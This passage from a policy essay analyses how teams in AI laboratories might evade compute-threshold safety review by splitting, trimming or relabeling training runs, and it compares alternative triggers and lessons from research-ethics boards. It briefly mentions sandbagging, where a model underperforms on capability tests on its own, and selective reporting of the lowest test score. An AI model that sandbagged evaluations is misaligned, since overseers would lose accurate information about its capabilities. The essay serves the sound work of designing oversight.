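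Suppose the tax rate rises from 20% to 30% at $50,000. There would normally be two taxpayers for every dollar of income around that point, but an economist counts 2,500 extra taxpayers at $50,000. They must have come from the next $1,250 of income, so the highest earner among them would otherwise have earned $51,250, which is 2.5% above the threshold. The share people keep of each extra dollar falls by 12.5%, from 80 cents to 70. Dividing 2.5% by 12.5% gives an elasticity of 0.2.

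The formula also predicts how much bunching a given step will cause. At a kink, the cluster grows in proportion to the step, so halving Δt halves B. A notch causes much more bunching for a given change in the rate. Suppose the same taxpayers faced a notch at $50,000 that raised the rate on their whole income from 20% to 21%. The equation in Kleven and Waseem puts the marginal buncher at about $54,000. That is about three times as far as the marginal buncher moves at the kink, though the rate changes by only a tenth as much. Even people with an elasticity of zero would bunch at a notch, because just above it they would be working more for less money.

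Nobody can yet put numbers for AI teams into the formula, because it needs the counterfactual distribution. Blomquist, Newey and colleagues (2017) showed in *On Bunching and Identification of the Taxable Income Elasticity* that a cluster reveals responsiveness only under assumptions about that distribution. The theory is still useful for comparing designs, which takes only a simple model.

### A two-week review as a notch

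Take the invented laboratory again, with its limit T of 10^24 FLOP. Suppose each team has a fixed compute budget that it would normally use in full, that ten times more compute is worth ten weeks of research progress, and that review delays a run by two weeks. For a team whose budget allows a run of size C, the compute beyond the limit is worth

10 × log10(C / T) weeks.

A team does better by stopping at T whenever the extra compute would gain it less than two weeks of progress, the time it would lose waiting for review. This is true for every planned size between T and 10^0.2 × T, or 1.58T. A team planning a run of 1.3T would gain 1.1 weeks and lose two, so it trims the run. A team planning 1.58T is the marginal buncher, because it would gain exactly as much as it lost. If review took only half a week, the range would end at 10^0.05 × T, or 1.12T. In a laboratory that plans 50 runs a year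 for each tenfold range of sizes, the two-week review gives ten teams a reason to trim, compared with two or three for the half-week review.

Assuming a fixed budget may understate the incentive to trim a run. A team that pays for its compute will enlarge a run until more compute is no longer worth the price. The last part of the run is then barely worth buying, so the team loses almost nothing by giving it up. With a constant price per FLOP and the same value of progress, the two-week review makes trimming worthwhile for every run planned below about 3.1T, and the half-week review does so for every run planned below about 1.7T. Shortening the review still helps, but less than in the first calculation.

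The example also leaves out splitting. The team with the 70-billion-parameter model plans a run of 2.1T. If its only alternative were to trim the run, it would accept review, because the extra compute is worth 3.2 weeks. But a team that splits its run gives up no compute, so it gains by avoiding even a half-week review. The example omits frictions, the chance that reviewers refuse, and any help a team gets from review, too. These would move the end of the range in different directions for different teams, so a real log would contain fewer runs just above the limit but no clean gap.

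### More tiers, or duties that grow with size

The laboratory could shrink the step by replacing its two-week review with four half-week stages, at thresholds of T, 2T, 4T and 8T. Teams would then have a reason to trim a planned run only if it was less than 12% above one of these thresholds. About ten teams a year would have a reason to trim, the same number as under the single threshold, but none would give up more than 11% of its compute, compared with as much as 37% before. If teams pay for their compute, the four small steps would cause more trimming than the one large step.

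The US Gas Guzzler Tax, which applies to cars with poor fuel economy, shows that a tax with many steps can work badly. Slemrod puts the average step at about $800 per car. A carmaker just short of a step can save that amount by improving fuel economy by a tenth of a mile per gallon, while one far from any step has little reason to improve it. He and a colleague estimated that the changes carmakers made in response to the steps left society worse off once carmakers' costs were counted, whereas a smooth incentive would have produced a net gain.

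Tiers also help when reviewers are scarce. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projected that 165 models would exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028 and 81 would exceed 10^26, with the yearly increase growing. A light duty at T and heavier ones further up would let reviewers spend most of their time on the largest runs. However, runs just above T would get less than the full review they get today. The laboratory could avoid this by starting the tiers below T, but that would put new duties on small experiments that are now exempt.

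A continuous schedule does without steps. Suppose the review took no time at T and grew steadily to two weeks at 2T:

review time = 2 × log2(C / T) weeks, for C between T and 2T

A run of 1.5T would then face 1.2 weeks of review, while its compute beyond T is worth 1.8 weeks. With fixed budgets, no team would gain by trimming a run of any size. Reviewers could vary the number of tests they require, the length of the written assessment or how many people read it. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which a working group wrote at the governor's request, offers a precedent. It favors incident reporting in which the amount of paperwork depends on how severe the incident was.

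Staff might find such a schedule confusing. Since 2004 Germany has had an income tax whose marginal rate rises continuously over some ranges, and some observers think it is workable because so many people file with government software. A launch form could likewise calculate the review time as soon as an engineer enters the planned size. False beliefs about the schedule are harder to fix. Slemrod estimates that at least half of the undergraduates starting his public finance course think US tax brackets are notches, and that about a quarter still think so at the end. Researchers who believe that crossing T brings the full two weeks will keep stopping at T, even if the actual review would be shorter.

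A smooth schedule also needs the lineage-based sum, because otherwise a team could split its run into exempt parts. With that sum, the second stage of the three-stage plan triggers about one week of review, and the third raises the total to the full two weeks.

None of this addresses relabeling. The invented laboratory exempts ablations of any size, which creates what Slemrod calls a characteristic notch, a jump in burden that depends on what something is instead of how much of it there is. When Indonesia taxed motorcycles more lightly than cars, manufacturers built a three-wheeled motorcycle with benches for up to eight passengers. Slemrod cites theoretical work he did with Kleven, which found that the more alike two goods are, the smaller the tax difference between them should be. By that reasoning, the laboratory should give large ablations a shorter review instead of none, because they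 can be very similar to production runs.

### Random review and uncertain lines

The laboratory could also review a random sample of the runs below the limit. A small sample would barely change the incentive to trim runs. If reviewers pick 5% of these runs, a team that stops at T still expects to save 1.9 of the two weeks, and the range where trimming is worthwhile shrinks only from 1.58T to 1.55T. It is more useful for finding false labels and learning what kind of work takes place below the limit.

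Removing the notch requires the chance of review to rise toward 100% as runs approach the limit. Suppose the chance equals a run's size C divided by the limit T. A run at 97% of the limit then has a 97% chance of review, so trimming a run to just below T gains almost nothing. Splitting a run leads to more reviews, because three stages of 0.7T would get 2.1 reviews in total on average, while the undivided run would get one. But in a laboratory with 50 runs a year in each tenfold range of sizes, this rule adds about 22 reviews a year, and more if small experiments outnumber large ones, as they probably do. Reviewers could save time by keeping these reviews brief, but brief reviews would deter less.

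Choosing teams for review by lottery at least gives the selected teams no reason to feel suspected, provided that the laboratory explains the lottery and managers can't influence it.

Teams can't size their runs to fall just below a limit they don't know. The laboratory might keep its limit secret, or draw a new one between T/2 and 2T for each run after the team has filed its plan. Under the second method, the chance of review would rise from zero at T/2 to 100% at 2T. If the limits were spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, ten times more compute would add about 3.3 weeks of expected review and ten weeks of progress, so a team that trimmed its run would lose more progress than it saved in review time.

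The drawback of random limits is that teams can't prepare for them. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* points out that developers prepare better when they know early that a rule will cover them, and that some duties make no sense if they are imposed late. A team can't apply new standards to its training data after it has finished training. Random limits also treat identical runs differently, which is easier to defend for a short check than for a two-week delay.

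A fixed secret limit would leak, because researchers would compare notes on whose runs went to review, and well-connected teams would work out the number first. A legislature could hardly use a secret limit, since companies need to know what the law requires to obey it. A government can publish a limit that changes every year, which helps it keep up with growing run sizes, but developers can bunch below each new figure as soon as it appears.

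### Duties that cannot come in degrees

Supporters of a fixed limit and an anti-splitting rule have a good objection to all these designs, which is that some duties are all or nothing. A team either has approval to start a run or it does not. Slemrod accepts the point for taxes, calling notches "inevitable" where the rules themselves come in separate versions. For example, US corporations with more than $10 million in assets must file a detailed reconciliation of their accounts with their taxable income, and small firms in many countries may use a simplified sales tax.

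He also credits a sharp line with confining disputes to the cases near it. A student with a letter grade complains only if the next letter was close, while every student with a score out of 100 has a point to argue for. Slemrod finds that, in general, notches are worse than smooth schedules unless administrative cost or ease of understanding matters. Both matter a great deal in a laboratory with a handful of reviewers, which favors a short schedule that staff can remember over a finely graded one.

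Approval can stay all or nothing while the work leading up to it is phased in. A team could register its plan at a quarter of the limit and submit a short risk assessment at half, leaving only the decision for when the run reaches T. The laboratory could also let the run start before the review is finished. On 1,000 chips, the invented 49-day run takes 23 days to reach 10^24 FLOP. If the team files on launch day, a two-week review ends nine days before the run reaches the limit, and the team loses no time. On 4,000 chips, the run would reach the limit on day six and have to pause for about eight days, so a team with faster hardware would need to file earlier.

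Under this arrangement, a refusal also sets a team back less near the threshold. The team keeps the checkpoint it has at T, which needed no approval, and loses only the compute it had planned to use beyond that point. For a run of 1.1T, that loss equals about 0.4 weeks of progress. The actual loss would be somewhat larger, because engineers tune a run's settings to its planned length. The jump at the threshold returns if reviewers can forbid any use of the model, because a team that stopped at T would not have faced that risk.

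Starting early also makes it harder for reviewers to refuse a run, because by the time they decide, the team may have spent three weeks and a large sum on it. The laboratory can limit that pressure by making the team write down, before launch, which test results would stop the run at T.

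## The case for reviewing by capability or by company instead of by compute

A gradual schedule reduces the incentive to stop just short of a compute limit, but it is still based on compute. Some critics would stop using compute as the measure. They argue that developers can hold training compute down while their models keep improving, so they can stay under the limit without giving up much capability.

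Sara Hooker made this case in a 2024 essay, when she headed the research arm of Cohere, a Canadian AI company. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) quotes her as calling fixed thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024), a policy primer based on the essay, describes how thresholds could give a developer an incentive to limit its training compute and make up the difference with better fine-tuning. The developer might also keep the amount of biological data in its training set low, because President Biden's executive order on AI set a limit of 10^23 operations for biological models and 10^26 for others. Reducing the biological data is close to relabeling, since it moves the model into a category with a limit a thousand times higher.

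Cohere supports its argument with examples of small models that beat larger ones, such as Llama-3 8B, which beat Falcon 180B. Falcon has 180 billion parameters to Llama's 8 billion, a 22-fold difference, but it used only about five times as much training compute. Llama-3 8B trained on about 15 trillion tokens, which comes to 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP, and Falcon 180B trained on 3.5 trillion, which comes to 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP. Still, Meta released Llama-3 8B only seven months after Falcon 180B appeared, and a fivefold cut in compute is enough to take many models below a fixed limit.

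The legal scholar Sandra Wachter similarly objects that developers can optimize a model to fall under the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP. Dean Ball, an American policy analyst, observed in *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*, published in Hyperdimensional, that California's SB 1047 would probably not have covered o1-preview or o1-mini, OpenAI's first reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. The bill was meant for the next generation of frontier models, but it was out of date before the governor vetoed it.

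Ball also described splitting a run by place instead of by time. Some proposals would require a data center to identify any customer who uses enough compute to train a large model. A developer could stay below that limit at each data center by spreading one run over several of them. The developer's own lineage-based sum would still include the whole run, but no single data center could calculate that sum. Ball thought the technique might never work well enough, and he did not expect leading companies to use it this way. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* is more dismissive, arguing that a company spending hundreds of millions of dollars on a model is unlikely to lie to the government about it.

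### What a developer loses by cutting compute

The main reply came from Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler. Their paper, *Training Compute Thresholds*, argues that with a given model design and training method, a developer that cuts compute also cuts capability, and therefore risk. Benchmark scores are easier to manipulate, because a team can tune a model to score badly on one benchmark without losing any other ability. The paper accepts that better methods reduce the compute needed for a given ability, but calls this "natural progress rather than active circumvention".

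They also cited estimates that improvements made after pretraining, the main training run, can help as much as using five to twenty times more training compute. But they doubted that these would let a model "leapfrog" others pretrained with orders of magnitude more compute. They advised regulators to count only pretraining compute, partly because fine-tuning usually added only about 1% to the total.

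That advice is now outdated. In 2025, the research group Epoch AI and policy staff from Google DeepMind compared OpenAI's GPT-4o with o1, which OpenAI had probably built from it. The extra training for o1 was largely reinforcement learning, in which a model tries problems and the training program rewards good answers. This extra training probably took less than 10% of GPT-4o's pretraining compute. The score on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, rose from 48% to 77%, partly because o1 spends longer on each answer. Epoch AI estimates that spending the same compute on more pretraining would have made almost no difference. It also found that compute for this kind of training was growing tenfold every three to five months.

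Suppose a developer pretrains a model with 8 × 10^24 FLOP and adds 8 × 10^23 of reinforcement learning. The EU and California count both stages, but the second adds only 10%, so the total is 8.8 × 10^24, below the European threshold. If the reinforcement learning improves the model as much as multiplying its pretraining compute by five to twenty would, the model could match one pretrained with between 4 × 10^25 and 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP and given no reinforcement learning.

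Heim and Koessler's narrower claim still holds. At any given time, a team already using its best methods gets a weaker model if it cuts compute. But a developer can now stay below the limit by choosing where to use its compute, and most of Anthropic's 2026 models stayed below 10^26 while some advanced the frontier. If models stay below the limit because of progress rather than evasion, a regulator can lower the limit, as Article 51(3) of the AI Act allows the European Commission to do. However, a lower limit would also cover more small developers.

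Lowering the threshold would not address inference compute, which can make up for less training, though only up to a point. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) notes that a GPT-4-level model given 100,000 times its normal inference compute might not make good use of most of it. The paper considers counting inference compute toward the threshold but describes serious problems with this, because the total would then depend on how people use the model. It suggests a second, lower training compute threshold for some systems instead.

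### Capability tests

A capability trigger sends a model to review when it scores above a set mark on tests of, for example, hacking or biological knowledge. If the tests are good, a model that becomes capable enough through better training methods will still be reviewed, because the tests measure what training produced. The weakness of this trigger is that a model's score also depends on how testers word the questions, which tools they let it use and how long they let it work. A company that puts less effort into bringing out a model's best performance, which evaluators call elicitation, gets a lower score from the same model.

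Heim and Koessler rate training compute "high" for how difficult it is to circumvent, and capability tests only "low to medium". Companies can choose which tests to run. They can also make a model underperform on purpose, or the model can do so on its own, which researchers call sandbagging.

A company can also avoid review by testing a model several times and reporting only the lowest score, because scores vary by chance. Suppose the invented laboratory reviews every model that answers at least half of a 200-question test correctly, and a model's true success rate is 52%. The model has about a 26% chance of scoring below half on one test. If the team runs four separate sets of 200 questions and reports only the lowest score, the chance rises to about 70%. An honest team could do this without noticing, by rerunning a test that seemed to have gone wrong. The laboratory can prevent this by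 logging every attempt and fixing the questions, tools and number of tries in advance.

Timing is harder to fix, because a capability trigger can delay a deployment but not the start of a training run. The laboratory could test checkpoints during a run, but a checkpoint taken before reinforcement learning may score far below the finished model.

### Pretraining loss

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), proposed a measure between compute and capability. Pretraining loss records how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. For a text of N tokens,

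loss = −(1/N) × (ln p1 + ln p2 + … + ln pN)

where each p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. A loss of 0.69 means a perplexity of 2, so the model is on average as unsure as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. Lower is better, and a team that wanted to avoid review would therefore keep its loss above the limit.

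Pachocki wants developers to agree on "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements, and to stop at each one until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes him as expecting new transformative capabilities at a log-perplexity (another name for the loss) of about 0.68 to 0.7. Such a limit would pause development, but a laboratory could use the same number to trigger a review.

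Loss reflects better methods as well as more compute, which answers much of Ball's complaint. But loss leaves out reinforcement learning, as Kaplan objected in Anthropic's reply. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Kaplan compared OpenAI's losses with scores on a capabilities index that combines many benchmarks. GPT-4o, o1 and o3 had losses between 0.902 and 0.904, yet they scored 127, 142.5 and 149. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss, about 0.876, but scored only 137. A limit on loss could therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 and let through o3, which was more capable.

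The gap between loss and capability can last for years. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that OpenAI's loss hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, except in the larger GPT-4.5. But Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since. A loss limit would therefore give reviewers more information now than in 2024, but it would also give developers a reason to shift effort from pretraining back to reinforcement learning. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, relays Anthropic's warning that a cap on pretraining would push laboratories to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has alignment problems of its own.

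A developer could also raise a model's measured perplexity without weakening the model. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the extreme example of a model that never writes the letter Z. It assigns zero probability to every token containing a Z, so its loss becomes infinite the first time one appears, though it might be extremely capable otherwise. Auditors would spot this by reading the training code and data, or by briefly retraining the model to bring out what the company had suppressed. They would have more trouble with a company that changed its training objective, for example to predicting several tokens at once, for reasons that might be sincere. Larsen and colleagues still favor the proposal because they expect auditors to notice the worst gaming and improve the standard.

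Loss per token is also hard to compare between companies. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models divide text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers the loss per token. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 1,000. If one divides it into 1,300 tokens and the other into 1,600, their losses per token are 0.77 and 0.63, and they fall on opposite sides of a limit of 0.7. Measuring loss per character would solve this. The problem hardly arises inside one laboratory, because reviewers can give every team the same test text and the same way of dividing it. Reviewers would still miss whatever the team does after pretraining.

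### Spending and company size

A limit on a project's spending is similar to a compute limit, since compute is a large part of the cost. But it is easier to evade, because the cost depends on the price set for compute. Heim and Koessler estimated in 2024 that 10^26 operations would cost about $70 million at $1.80 per chip-hour. At $3, the same run would cost $117 million, so a company that owns its chips could choose an internal price that puts the run on either side of a $100 million limit. The final version of SB 1047 addressed this by using the average market price of cloud computing at the start of training.

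Even when developers report costs honestly, a dollar threshold exempts larger runs over time. Heim and Koessler cite an estimate that the compute a dollar buys doubles roughly every two years. A run that costs $100 million today would cost about $50 million in two years, so it would fall below a $100 million review threshold without anyone trying to avoid review. Better training methods meanwhile make each run of that size more productive.

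Company size is much harder to change. In 2025 Ball and the law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed regulating the large companies that develop the most powerful models, instead of regulating individual models. A company's yearly spending on AI research and development could determine whether it is covered. Epoch AI also lists regulating organizations as an option, because it avoids disputes over which kinds of compute to count.

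A company with a $5 billion research budget cannot get below a $1 billion limit by rearranging a few training runs. It would have to split up, and if the rule counts affiliates together, that would work only if the parent gave up control of the new company. Few executives would give up control of a frontier laboratory to avoid reporting requirements. The difficult cases are joint ventures that no partner controls and outside firms that train models under contract. A limit based on research spending would cover a well-funded laboratory that has no product, but one based on revenue would miss it. Either would miss a small company that cheaply builds a dangerous model from someone else's published weights.

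The table shows how splitting, relabeling and bunching might look under each trigger.

| Trigger | Splitting | Relabeling | Bunching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability tests | Testing a model apart from the tools or other models it will work with | Submitting an early checkpoint as the finished model | Too many scores just below the mark |
| Pretraining loss | Moving part of the training into stages that the measure leaves out | Calling a late stage of text prediction "post-training" | Too many models with a loss just above the limit |
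| Project spending | Dividing one budget among departments or financial years | Booking training costs as general infrastructure | Too many projects just under the limit |
| Company size | Dividing a laboratory among companies that do not count as affiliates | Booking AI research under another line of business | Too many companies just under the limit |

### Two triggers, and designation from below

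Regulators can combine these measures, but the order matters. If compute is the first filter, as Heim and Koessler recommend, a developer that stays under the compute limit also avoids the capability tests. Separate triggers, which Casper and colleagues propose for cost and compute, would close that gap.

Adding a second threshold helps only if the same change does not lower both measures. Project spending adds little to a compute threshold, because a smaller training run also costs less. Capability tests are a better addition. Replacing pretraining with reinforcement learning lowers a developer's compute but may raise its model's test score, and testing with little effort lowers the score without reducing compute. A developer that falls below both limits under honest testing has probably built a weaker model, so reviewers have less reason to object.

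The drawback is the cost of testing models below the compute limit. Transformer warns that testing every new model for dangerous capabilities would mean thousands of pointless evaluations and could ruin startups. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) adds that cost and compute may be the only workable proxies until governments can evaluate models well, and that requiring registration has little downside beyond extra paperwork. A laboratory could limit the expense by requiring a short, fixed test only for runs within a factor of ten of its limit. In the invented laboratory, that means 50 tests a year.

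According to Faisal, Kaplan proposes combining more measures: a capability score taken after all training, tests of whether models can evade safety monitoring, and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Third-party auditors working inside the laboratories would check the results. A developer would find it hard to keep all of these numbers low at once, but the scheme depends heavily on auditors with deep access.

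Under Articles 51 and 52 of the EU AI Act, the European Commission can designate a model as posing systemic risk even if it was trained with less than 10^25 FLOP. The Commission can do this on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. It considers criteria in an annex to the Act, including the model's size, training data, test results and number of users. It presumes that a model has a high impact on the market once it has 10,000 registered business users in the EU. A provider must wait six months after the designation before asking for a reassessment.

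This power weakens the incentive to stop just short of the threshold, because a developer that reaches the same ability as a model above it with less counted compute may still have to accept the full duties. A developer whose model is actually weaker has little to fear. However, the Commission first has to learn about the model. Providers below the threshold have no duty to notify it, so it depends on published test results, user numbers and complaints, most of which appear only after release. A model used only inside the company leaves few such signs. A laboratory's own reviewers are better placed because they can see the log. If they may call in a run of any size, they should have to give a written reason, because otherwise teams cannot predict when review applies.

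### What company-level duties leave unsolved

If legal duties depend on the company, splitting a run does not reduce them. A company above the limit has the same duties whether it records one run of 2.1 × 10^24 FLOP or three of 7 × 10^23. It also has more reason to look for split runs itself, because it is responsible for all its work and cannot argue that a model fell below a compute threshold.

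But somebody inside the company still needs a way to choose which experiments to review. If the invented laboratory plans 50 runs a year for each tenfold range of sizes, it has 200 between 10^20 and 10^24 FLOP. If a full review takes one person two weeks, those runs alone would keep eight people busy all year. With two reviewers, the laboratory must leave out three-quarters of them.

Teams can game any predictable method of choosing what to review. If reviewers take the largest runs, teams can split or trim them. If reviewers choose by purpose, teams can relabel their runs, and if they ask for a forecast of the model's abilities, teams can understate the forecast. Reviewers can change their method as soon as they notice a pattern, which a legislature cannot do. But researchers still have the same incentive to avoid review, because a two-week delay is just as long whether the duty behind it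 applies to the run or to the company.

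## The case for making review cheap and trusted inside the laboratory

Researchers object to more than the delays that review causes. Some scholars of organizations argue that staff also bypass a review when they find it arbitrary or pointless, or when nobody explains its decisions. If these scholars are right, a laboratory that wants fewer split and relabeled runs should start by improving the review.

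Much of the evidence concerns research on human subjects. In the United States, an institutional review board (IRB) must approve most federally funded studies of people before they begin. Its members usually work for the same university or hospital as the researchers and rely on the researchers' own descriptions of their plans. The rules also exempt some categories of work. Review inside an AI laboratory would probably have all these features. Complaints about the boards continue. In *Science Is the Thing*, Morris, Jussim and colleagues (2025) call for a new balance between boards and investigators.

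### How researchers get around ethics boards

In *The IRB Paradox* (2005), the psychologists Patricia Keith-Spiegel and Gerald Koocher argued that overzealous review boards may encourage investigators who feel unjustly treated to deceive them, and will rarely detect the deceit. In one account they collected, an investigator who found her board arrogant and unresponsive gathered most of her data through class assignments and homework. When the results interested her, she asked the board for permission to use the data, which she had supposedly collected for teaching. Another submitted elaborate plans that he knew would bore the reviewers, and left out or distorted whatever they might object to. A third routinely began collecting data before approval because she thought reviews took too long, and a fourth never applied for approval.

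The homework case is an example of relabeling. An AI team would do much the same if it logged a large run as an ablation and asked for review only once the model turned out well.

These accounts show how people avoid review, but not how often. The researchers' grant plan, listed on Grantome, describes the collection of incidents as a pilot project alongside two larger studies. In *Fairness and common sense can ease tensions* (2006), a trade publication interview, Koocher recalls mailing more than 1,000 anonymous questionnaires and getting about 400 to 600 replies. Some people called to tell their stories, and those with a grievance had the most reason to call.

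Keith-Spiegel explains the behavior with organizational justice theory, which predicts more misconduct where employees think the system is unfair. In another interview, *Over regulating can put subjects at risk* (2006), she says that people judge the fairness of the procedure, the respect they receive and the explanation given with a decision. One colleague's board announced refusals in a form letter with an X in a box marked "Disapproved".

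She also ran an experiment in which researchers read about an investigator who broke the rules after a board turned him down. The versions differed in how fairly the board had treated him. Readers who thought the board had been unfair still disagreed with what he did, but they sympathized with him much more. Because the experimenters varied the board's fairness, this is better evidence of cause than a survey would be, though it measures sympathy, not behavior. Sympathy still matters in a laboratory because the people most likely to notice a split run are the team's own colleagues.

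### What the surveys found

Martinson and colleagues (2006), in *Scientists' perceptions of organizational justice and self-reported misbehaviors*, found that scientists who saw procedures or the distribution of rewards as unfair reported more misbehavior of their own. A follow-up, *The importance of organizational justice in ensuring research integrity* (2010), used a survey mailed to 5,000 faculty members at 50 leading US research universities. Those who felt unfairly treated reported more misconduct and less of the conduct that scientists regard as ideal. Overcommitment to work strengthened the link between unfair treatment and misbehavior, which should concern any laboratory where staff work long hours to meet a release date.

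Both studies covered the workplace in general. Tartaro and Levy (2015), in *IRB Requirements and Review Processes*, surveyed criminal justice researchers about their review boards. Those who were more satisfied with their board had lower odds of breaking its rules, even after controlling for how much research each person did. But nearly all respondents said they complied with the seven practices in the survey, so either avoidance is rare in that field or people don't admit to it on questionnaires.

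All of this survey evidence is correlational. Unfair treatment may lead people to break rules, but rule-breakers may also call the board unfair to excuse themselves, and a badly run department may cause both the resentment and the misconduct. The link is also modest in other workplaces. *Dark Tetrad and workplace deviance* cites average correlations with behavior that harms the employer or coworkers of −0.22 for fair procedures and −0.28 for fair outcomes. Statistically, fair procedures therefore account for about 5% of the variation in that behavior, and fair outcomes for about 8%. A laboratory with perfectly fair review should still expect some teams to avoid it.

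A bad review process can produce violations through confusion as well as resentment. In *More Than Cheating*, Spellecy and May (2012) borrow the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart's argument that people cannot obey a rule if they can't find out what it requires. They cite research showing that different boards disagree about the same study, including how risky it is and whether it needs a full review, and add that a single board may read the rules differently depending on who attends the meeting. A researcher who claims an exemption under such a system may be lying or may have guessed wrong. An engineer who has seen reviewers accept one large ablation as exempt and question the next also has to guess what the rules require.

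Spellecy and May also argue, more controversially, that a system loses legitimacy when the people under it stop accepting it. Rejection alone can't discredit a rule, since people who profit from breaking a good rule may reject it too. But researchers' complaints about review are worth checking. Besides slow and unclear reviews, they object to boards demanding changes unrelated to safety, such as improvements to a study's design or to the wording of a consent form.

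### When unofficial research pays off

Companies also have researchers who work around their managers, and some of that work turns out to be valuable. In *Going Underground*, Criscuolo, Salter and Ter Wal (2014) studied "bootlegging", which is research that employees pursue without formal approval, often out of senior managers' sight, in the hope of benefiting the company. They interviewed 35 people at a large technology company they call Neptune and surveyed all 600 of its senior scientists and engineers. Of the 408 who responded, 238 gave answers complete enough to analyze.

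Neptune gave its researchers no free time for personal projects. They had to account for their hours, which managers audited. Yet the researchers in the sample said they had spent an average of 14% of their time on unofficial work in 2007. One product developer said it was wrong to ask managers about a new idea because "they all say no". A senior engineer described a product that management had rejected twice. He and a colleague made some by hand and gave it to ten consumers, nine of whom liked it.

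Researchers who spent more time on unofficial work tended to receive higher ratings later. A committee of managers rated each researcher's contribution every year and gave about a quarter of the sample the top rating. Researchers who had spent 23% of their time on unofficial work in 2007, instead of the average 14%, had an estimated 17% higher probability of a top rating three years later. Criscuolo and colleagues suggest that unofficial work let researchers explore directions outside their assigned projects and wait for persuasive evidence before letting anyone judge an idea.

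This is a serious argument against requiring approval for every small experiment. Early results are often weak, and a reviewer who sees them may stop work that would have succeeded. However, extra unofficial time made no difference in units with few top-rated researchers, or in units where colleagues did little unofficial work themselves. *Bootlegging and Individual Innovation Performance*, a 2022 chapter by Huang, Xiang and colleagues, likewise finds that creative people with high status benefit.

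Partway through the study, Neptune introduced stricter selection of early-stage projects. Afterwards, researchers reported spending less time on unofficial work on average, as one would expect if the tighter control worked. Those who increased their unofficial work anyway were less likely to get a top rating. Criscuolo and colleagues think these researchers lost touch with the company's goals and with colleagues who might have helped them. But the study has no control group, covers one company and relies on researchers' memories of how they spent their time three years earlier. It can't establish that the new system caused either change.

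The ratings also measured value to the company, including sales, and were not designed to assess danger. A researcher who skipped a safety check and built a profitable product could still have received the top rating. The study therefore supports leaving small experiments alone, but it does not justify allowing unreviewed runs above the laboratory's limit.

Neptune's researchers were hiding from people who would decide whether their ideas deserved funding. A safety reviewer decides whether an experiment is too risky, and an AI laboratory should keep that decision separate from funding. If reviewers comment on whether an experiment is interesting, or pass early plans to the managers who allocate chips, teams will have the same reason to hide. Reviewers should ask only about risk and keep the rest of the plan confidential.

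### Splitting without bad intent

A team can end up splitting a run without anyone thinking about safety. Whoever controls the next block of money or equipment often decides what a company does. Joseph Bower, a Harvard professor, and Clark Gilbert wrote about how managers' everyday decisions shape a company's strategy. In a blog post on their article, John Caddell relates that senior leaders can set a strategy but have very little direct part in carrying it out. Innosight, a consulting firm, gives the example of Intel, which still spent a third of its research budget on memory chips when it was leaving that business but had not yet announced it.

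In an AI laboratory, that next block is often chip time. Suppose the invented laboratory's cluster group allocates chips for no more than 16 days at a time. The team with the 49-day plan would divide it into stages to fit the schedule. Its manager might like this, because stopping after a disappointing first stage is easier than defending a large commitment. Each stage would then fall below the review limit, though nobody had chosen its size to avoid review.

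A ban on deliberate splitting would not apply to this team, and accusing it of breaking one would be unfair. The lineage-based sum would catch the second stage, but the laboratory could also remove the reason for splitting by letting teams reserve chips for a whole plan and request review on the same form. It should look for other procedures that reward dividing work into small pieces, such as a spending limit above which a team leader needs a director's signature.

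### Changes to the review

Machine learning teams try many small variations quickly, and the result of one experiment often determines the next, so reviewing each run separately fits poorly with how they work. Because little is public about laboratories' own reviews, the following changes are inferences from universities, hospitals and Neptune.

The laboratory could approve a whole series of experiments at once. Suppose a team wants to compare eight training recipes at 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP each, just above the invented limit. If each review takes one person two weeks, eight reviews take 16 weeks of staff time. One application could instead cover all eight runs, with a total limit of 10^25 FLOP and an expiry date. Even if one person needed three weeks to review it, the laboratory would save 13 weeks of staff time. The reviewer would also see that the project needs 9.6 × 10^24 FLOP in total, which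 they couldn't learn from any one of eight separate applications.

Series approval also removes much of the reason to split, since a plan needs one application whether the team runs it as one job or three. But a team could ask for permission to do "pretraining research" and treat it as covering everything, so the application should be specific enough for an outsider to tell from the log whether a run belongs to the series. The team should have to return for review if it adds a new kind of data, starts reinforcement learning that it did not mention, or decides to deploy one of the models.

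Shortening the review reduces the gain from trimming a run, as the earlier calculations showed, and a stated turnaround time would also help teams plan. At $1.80 per chip-hour, the price in Heim and Koessler's 2024 estimate, 1,000 reserved chips cost about $300,000 a week. A team that doesn't know when approval will come must either risk leaving them idle or book them late. If reviewers miss the deadline, the application could go to a named senior manager who has to decide within two days. Automatic approval would be simpler, but it would encourage teams to file when reviewers were busiest.

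Teams should also be able to get advice before they apply. Koocher's ideal board helps researchers change a plan until it is acceptable, and he rejects the idea that such help is a conflict of interest. An AI laboratory could have one reviewer advise the team and another decide, to keep the advice and the decision independent. Spellecy and May add that reviewers should presume a plan is adequate and give a reason for each change they require. That presumption would suit ordinary experiments, but for the largest runs the team should have to show that its safeguards are good enough.

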